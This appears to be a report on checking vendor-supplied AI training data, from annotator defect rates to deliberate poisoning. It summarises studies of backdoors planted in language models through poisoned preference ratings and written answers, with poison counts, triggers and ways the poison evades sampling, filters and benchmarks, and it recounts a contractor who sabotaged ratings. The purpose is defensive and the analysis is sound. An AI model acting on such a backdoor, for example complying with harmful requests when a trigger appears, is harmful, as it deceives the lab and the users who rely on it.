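Staff turnover is a good first thing to track. Each week, the lab can use the annotators' codes to calculate what share of the tasks came from people who worked on the pilot. If those people have a 2% defect rate and their replacements have 6%, the overall rate reaches 4% when the replacements do half of the work.

To test whether the replacements are the problem, the lab can read 250 tasks from each group. If it finds five defects in the original group's work and 15 in the newcomers', luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two groups were equally careful, the newcomers would do at least this much worse only about 2% of the time. High turnover alone doesn't prove that quality has fallen, since new people can be better than those they replace, and experienced people can get bored.

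The lab should also ask the vendor to report changes in pay, time limits and project managers, and set them beside the defect rates:

| What the lab finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Newcomers make more mistakes, while the original team is as good as before | Weaker replacements, or poor training |
| Everyone gets worse in the same week | A pay cut, a shorter time limit or a change of instructions |
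| New tasks are worse, but answers to old pilot questions are as good as before | New tasks that are harder, or instructions that are less clear |
| Inspectors fault more of the old tasks as well | Stricter inspectors |

If the cause is the lab's own instructions or time limits, the lab should fix them and pay for the work. If the vendor has replaced its specialists with cheaper people, the lab can reread the stored batches to find out when this began. The vendor may reply, as Midler's factories did, that the customer approved the original sample, so the contract should state that approving a pilot doesn't change the standard for later batches. If the lab still holds part of the payment for the affected weeks, it can keep that money until the vendor replaces the defective tasks.

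## Whether checks for sloppy work also stop deliberate poisoning

A rising defect rate can alert a lab that a vendor has become careless, but someone who wants to harm the lab's model has good reason to deliver tasks without defects. Poisoning means deliberately placing data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. One well-studied form is the backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase or a topic, and then does what the attacker wants. For example, it might help with a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

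An annotator who pastes gibberish into 100 tasks produces 100 defects that any inspector who opens the work will see. A poisoner might do 90 tasks very well and use the other ten for the attack, while keeping all 100 within the written requirements, so even an inspector who read all of them might recommend giving the poisoner more work. If 1% of a dataset is junk, the model usually learns a little less, but a small amount of poison can add one harmful behaviour and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged.

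### How much poisoned preference data it took

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as a preference annotator. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which the same person wrote each prompt and marked the less harmful of two model answers. To simulate the attack, they added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the choice on those prompts, so the data favoured the more harmful answer. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

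The reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations (212 of about 42,500) cut its accuracy in picking the harmless answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Without the word, its accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data, or around 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the poisoned data covered a single harmful topic or if the researchers ran the final training stage twice. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that the method tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

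The attacker in this study resembles the one a lab should worry about, but the study assumed that nobody checks for hostile labels, and its models are now three years old. It also assumed that the lab trains the reward model and the chatbot on the same prompts. Using different prompts for each would make this particular attack harder.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the count, because the attack worked less well with two rounds of training on 3% poison than with one round on 5%. This is weak evidence, since the second round only repeated the same poisoned conversations. Separating count from share requires keeping the number of poisoned items fixed while adding clean data.

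Later work on preference data also mostly reports poisoning as a share of the data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models in eight scenarios and found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the strength of the effect. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effect sometimes spread to triggers absent from the poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two other results. In one, poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the ratings without a reward model. In the other, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

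The attacker in the second result calculated which labels to reverse. A contractor sees only the comparisons the vendor gives him, so he would probably need to reverse more. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can change only the labels arguably the most realistic threat to preference data. It also shows that an attacker can often get the same result with fewer reversed labels than a simple attack uses. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites theoretical work that found an attacker may need to add a large set of poisoned preferences to mislead this kind of training.

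In a batch of 10,000 ratings, these figures range from 30 poisoned ratings (0.3%) to 500 (5%). If the lab combines the batch with 90,000 ratings from elsewhere and the attack depends on the share of poisoned ratings, the attacker needs ten times as many.

### How many poisoned answers it took

For written answers, there is better evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

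Text for that first stage of training comes largely from the public web, so the figure of 250 has little bearing on vendors. A second group of experiments poisoned the questions and answers used to turn a trained model into an assistant, which are closer to what vendors sell. The researchers used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

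If this holds for a lab's own training, buying more honest data gives little protection. But there are several reasons for caution:

- The number depended on how strongly each example changed the model. In datasets of 1,000, it ranged from 20 to 90 as the researchers altered that setting.
- They ran most of the tests with 100,000 examples only once, because of the cost.
- In a similar experiment, where the trigger made a Llama model comply with harmful requests, they always included as many honest refusals as poisoned answers. The extra clean data consisted of harmless questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether thousands of extra refusals would have helped.

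Further training on clean data also weakened the attacks. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a lab that had been attacked probably would not. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier research in which backdoors in larger models survived standard safety training. They say they haven't demonstrated an attack that lasts through a realistic training process from start to finish.

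Their paper does note that labs often get this kind of data from external contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. It adds that researchers have studied the practical difficulty of infiltrating contractors less than the difficulty of poisoning the web.

### Poison in two datasets at once

A lab usually trains first on written answers and then on preference ratings, often from different vendors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on both, using Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The written answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and poisoning 90 of these (2%) was enough for a backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

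Training on clean preference data then brought the success rate close to zero, as if the lab had removed the backdoor. But it came back if the preference data contained some poison too. On the smallest model, the researchers got these results with direct preference optimisation:

| Poisoned share of the refusals | Poisoned share of the preference ratings | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
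| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 61% |
| None | 1.5% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The percentages are of datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 23 answers, so a small number of poisoned answers in one order can reduce the number of poisoned ratings needed in another.

When training used a reward model instead, poisoning either dataset alone did almost nothing. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. A lab that tested each vendor's data separately could therefore find both datasets apparently harmless and still end up with a backdoor.

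Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. The attacks did not reinforce each other in the same way, and when a prompt contained both triggers, the poison from the later stage dominated. Two people who dislike AI and act separately are therefore much less dangerous than a group that agrees on a trigger and places members at both vendors.

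All these researchers edited the datasets themselves. Three of the studies describe the edits in detail, but none of the three tested the poison against a vendor's reviewers or a lab's inspectors. They also didn't study poisoning in rubrics, which labs now buy in large numbers.

### A contractor who chose the worst answers

The best-documented saboteur is less sophisticated than the attackers in these experiments. The contractor who spoke to Cox sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose to sabotage the models' training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. They had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work, and according to the longer quotation in IBTimes Australia, they said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

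The account is anonymous and omits which companies were affected, how many ratings the contractor reversed, and whether anyone noticed. If the contractor did it often, ordinary checks should have caught it. Suppose careful annotators match an inspector's choice on 80% of comparisons. Someone who always picked the answer he thought was worse would match on about 20%, and someone who chose at random would match on 50%. Someone who reversed half his ratings and chose the rest at random would match on 35%, or seven of 20 comparisons on average, against 16 for a careful annotator. If the lab reviewed everyone who matched on ten or fewer of 20, it would catch him 95% of the time and flag a careful annotator less than 1% of the time.

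But the contractor said "sometimes". A contractor who is careful in 19 of 20 comparisons and picks the worse answer in the other would match the inspector 77% of the time, three points less than one who is always careful. Honest people probably differ from each other by more than that.

The contractor may also be right about the effect. If 300 people do equal amounts of work, each supplies a third of 1% of the ratings. If one of them reverses half of their ratings at random, on every subject and with no trigger, the other 299 people's ratings contradict any consistent pattern the model could learn from the reversals.

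Reversed ratings could matter more if they all concerned one subject. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons in a batch are about one company, and a saboteur chooses 30 of them to rate. He then controls 30% of what the model learns about the company from that batch. If the lab instead assigns tasks to 100 annotators at random, which costs almost nothing, he can expect to get only one of the comparisons about the company.

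### Ten poisoned tasks in a batch of 10,000

Suppose an attacker has poisoned ten of the 10,000 written answers in a batch, and an inspector reads the usual random sample of 200, or 2% of the batch. Each poisoned answer has a 98% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%.

The inspector then has to recognise it. A poisoned answer may be well written, and a reversed rating looks the same as a mistake or a minority opinion. If she recognises one in four of the poisoned tasks she reads, her chance of finding any falls to 5%:

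| Poisoned tasks in the batch | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that the inspector recognises at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 90 | 84% | 36% |
| 500 | over 99% | 92% |

Even then, a plan that allows five defects would let the lab accept the batch. The lab should classify any sign of deliberate tampering as a critical defect, for which the limit is zero.

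Ten poisoned answers would probably have little effect, since Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 in the GPT-3.5 experiments. But a lab trains on many batches together, so an attacker who places ten in each of five batches has placed 50. At most inspections, the lab will see either nothing or one strange task with no obvious connection to any other. Inspectors should therefore keep a common list of strange tasks from all batches and vendors, with the annotators' codes.

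To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten poisoned tasks in her sample, the inspector has to read about 2,600 tasks. At $45 each, that costs $117,000, or 12% of the price of a $1 million batch. She still may not recognize a poisoned task when she reads it, because she doesn't know what to look for.

If each task carries a permanent code for its annotator, recognising one poisoned task can lead the lab to the others. The lab can read that person's other 99 tasks for less than $4,500 and may find the remaining nine poisoned ones. Without the code, the lab can delete only the task it recognised, and the other nine stay in the training data.

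### The same checks against three kinds of people

The checks that work on careless people do much less against a patient saboteur, and an organised group can evade some of them by sharing the work:

| Check | Careless worker | Lone saboteur | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Rarely catches one | Mainly stops a return after a ban | Catches some false accounts, but no genuine recruits |
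| Gold items | Usually catches one | Catches one who is careless about it | Rarely |
| Agreement | Usually, unless people copy | Catches frequent sabotage | Rarely |
| Random sampling | Catches a batch with many defects | Rarely | Rarely |
| Audits of records | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, through shared payments or devices |
| Trend monitoring | Catches a widespread decline | Almost never | Almost never |
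| Limit on one person's share | Limits the damage | Strong if the attack needs many tasks | Forces the group to recruit more people |

Identity checks don't catch a careless specialist who uses her real name, and Cox's account gives no hint that the saboteur used a false one. The checks matter more against a group, because one person who wants ten accounts has to pass them ten times. But a group can also recruit people with genuine papers. At Mercor, the account manager who allegedly signed up his father and brother as experts didn't need to forge anything to get them onto the project. Nobody has accused the relatives of poisoning data.

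An attacker who uses a secret phrase has no reason to get a gold item wrong, because the lab wrote the item and the phrase isn't in it. Gold items are more likely to catch an attacker who reverses ratings on one subject. The lab can include comparisons with one clearly right answer on the subjects most likely to attract an attacker, such as dangerous weapons or a national government, but this only helps if the lab guesses the subject correctly.

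If a saboteur reverses ten of his 100 ratings, his agreement with careful colleagues falls from about 80% to 74%, but luck alone often moves a careful person's score by that much. The lab gets more protection by having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. If five of 100 annotators are colluding and the lab randomly assigns each ranking to someone other than the prompt's writer, a colluder's prompt reaches another colluder only 4% of the time, so only about two of 50 poisoned prompts would get the ranking the group wants. This method doesn't help when one person writes both the question and the answer. In that case, the lab can supply the questions itself, which keeps secret phrases out of them but doesn't stop attacks triggered by a subject.

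**Audits.** An audit of drafts, working times and payments is meant to check whether people did the work. A saboteur really does the work, so his records will be in order. A group of saboteurs leaves more evidence, such as several annotators whose pay goes to one account, or who recruited each other and use the same device. An independent reporting channel may also help catch a group, because one that tries to bribe annotators risks approaching an honest person who could report it.

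Trend monitoring would not catch ten poisoned tasks in 10,000. Even if inspectors recognised every one, the defect rate would rise only from 2% to 2.1%, which would not set off any of the alarms that catch a rise to 4%.

**Limits on one person's share.** If an attack on preference data really requires 5% of the ratings, a limit of 100 tasks per person in a batch of 10,000 means that at least five people have to conspire and poison everything they deliver. They would be easy to catch because their ratings would disagree with everyone else's. But if 50 written answers are enough, one person can supply them within the same limit. To prevent this, the lab could cap everyone at 40 tasks across all its orders, but a batch of 10,000 would then need 250 people. The vendor would have to recruit faster and check less carefully, and nobody would stay long enough to become good at the work.

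### Filters and tests of the trained model

Software can read every task, so it avoids the weakness of checking only a sample of 200. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text on data containing poisoned questions and answers planted by attackers. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best one missed most of it and scored 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged items that really were poison. The poisoned items looked like ordinary good answers on the right subject.

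Knowing about a poisoning attack may not be enough to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six ways of cleaning a poisoned dataset, in some cases with a defender who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it aimed at. It found that poisoning can survive such defences. A model wrote the poisoned data, though, and poison from human annotators may be easier or harder to filter.

An ablation can show whether a batch improves the model, but it is a poor test for poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the model would criticise AI, without being asked, when a related subject came up. Training on the poisoned data still raised the model's benchmark score. It also made the hidden behaviour more common, although the model had learned the poisoned preference more strongly than its answers to new prompts showed.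 A lab that looked only at the score would have paid for the batch and might have ordered another.

Souly and colleagues list tests designed to find backdoors. A lab can search prompts for strange text, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, or compare activity inside the model with patterns seen in poisoned models. All of these are still research problems. Searching for strange text, for instance, is difficult because it is also common in data that hasn't been poisoned.

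A lab can more easily control the order of training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. A lab can train early on data from new or poorly understood vendors and finish with the data whose makers it knows best. This depends on the last dataset being clean, since Sanderson and colleagues revived a suppressed backdoor by poisoning a later stage.

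### Does weak oversight let in both?

The Bulba case might be a reason to worry about poisoning. Some of the spammers whom Scale had caught reportedly came back, and if a spammer can return after a ban, so can a saboteur. If the vendor passes work to a firm that the lab never approved, neither the lab nor the vendor knows who might have had access to the data. On this view, a lab that sees a lot of spam should also worry about poisoning, because the same gaps in access control let in both spammers and saboteurs.

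The argument is stronger because attackers can choose where to apply. Spammers go wherever the pay is good, but an organised group will look for the vendor with the weakest checks. Suppose a lab buys 95,000 written answers from two careful vendors and 5,000 from a careless one. If the danger depends on the number of poisoned answers rather than their share of the data, 90 in the small order are as dangerous as 90 anywhere else, although they are only 0.09% of the total. Strict checks on the main suppliers give the lab little protection against poisoning if it trains on the small order without checking who wrote it.

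A clean quality record is very weak evidence that data hasn't been poisoned. A vendor could remove all its spam, pass every sample and report excellent gold scores while one of its best annotators plants a backdoor. In the experiments, poisoned reward models did as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, and the filters missed poisoned answers that looked good. Strict quality checks could even give a careful attacker a larger share of the work, because he passes them while careless annotators are removed.

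Both arguments are sound, but they concern different checks. Gold items, agreement figures, acceptance samples and trend charts measure the quality of the work, and passing them gives a lab almost no evidence about whether a careful attacker is present. Identity checks, approved subcontractors, permanent annotator codes, random assignment and caps on each person's share limit who can work on the data and how much of it each person handles. They also help the lab trace a suspicious task once someone finds it. Weak oversight of people lets in both spammers and saboteurs, and checking the work more strictly mainly keeps out the spammers.

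How much to spend on the second group of checks is a matter of judgement, because the only saboteur in this reporting was an amateur who doubted that the sabotage worked. Reading a quarter of every batch to look for poison would be hard to justify on that evidence. Random assignment, separate prompt writers and rankers, and permanent codes cost much less, and a lab needs the codes anyway to catch careless work.
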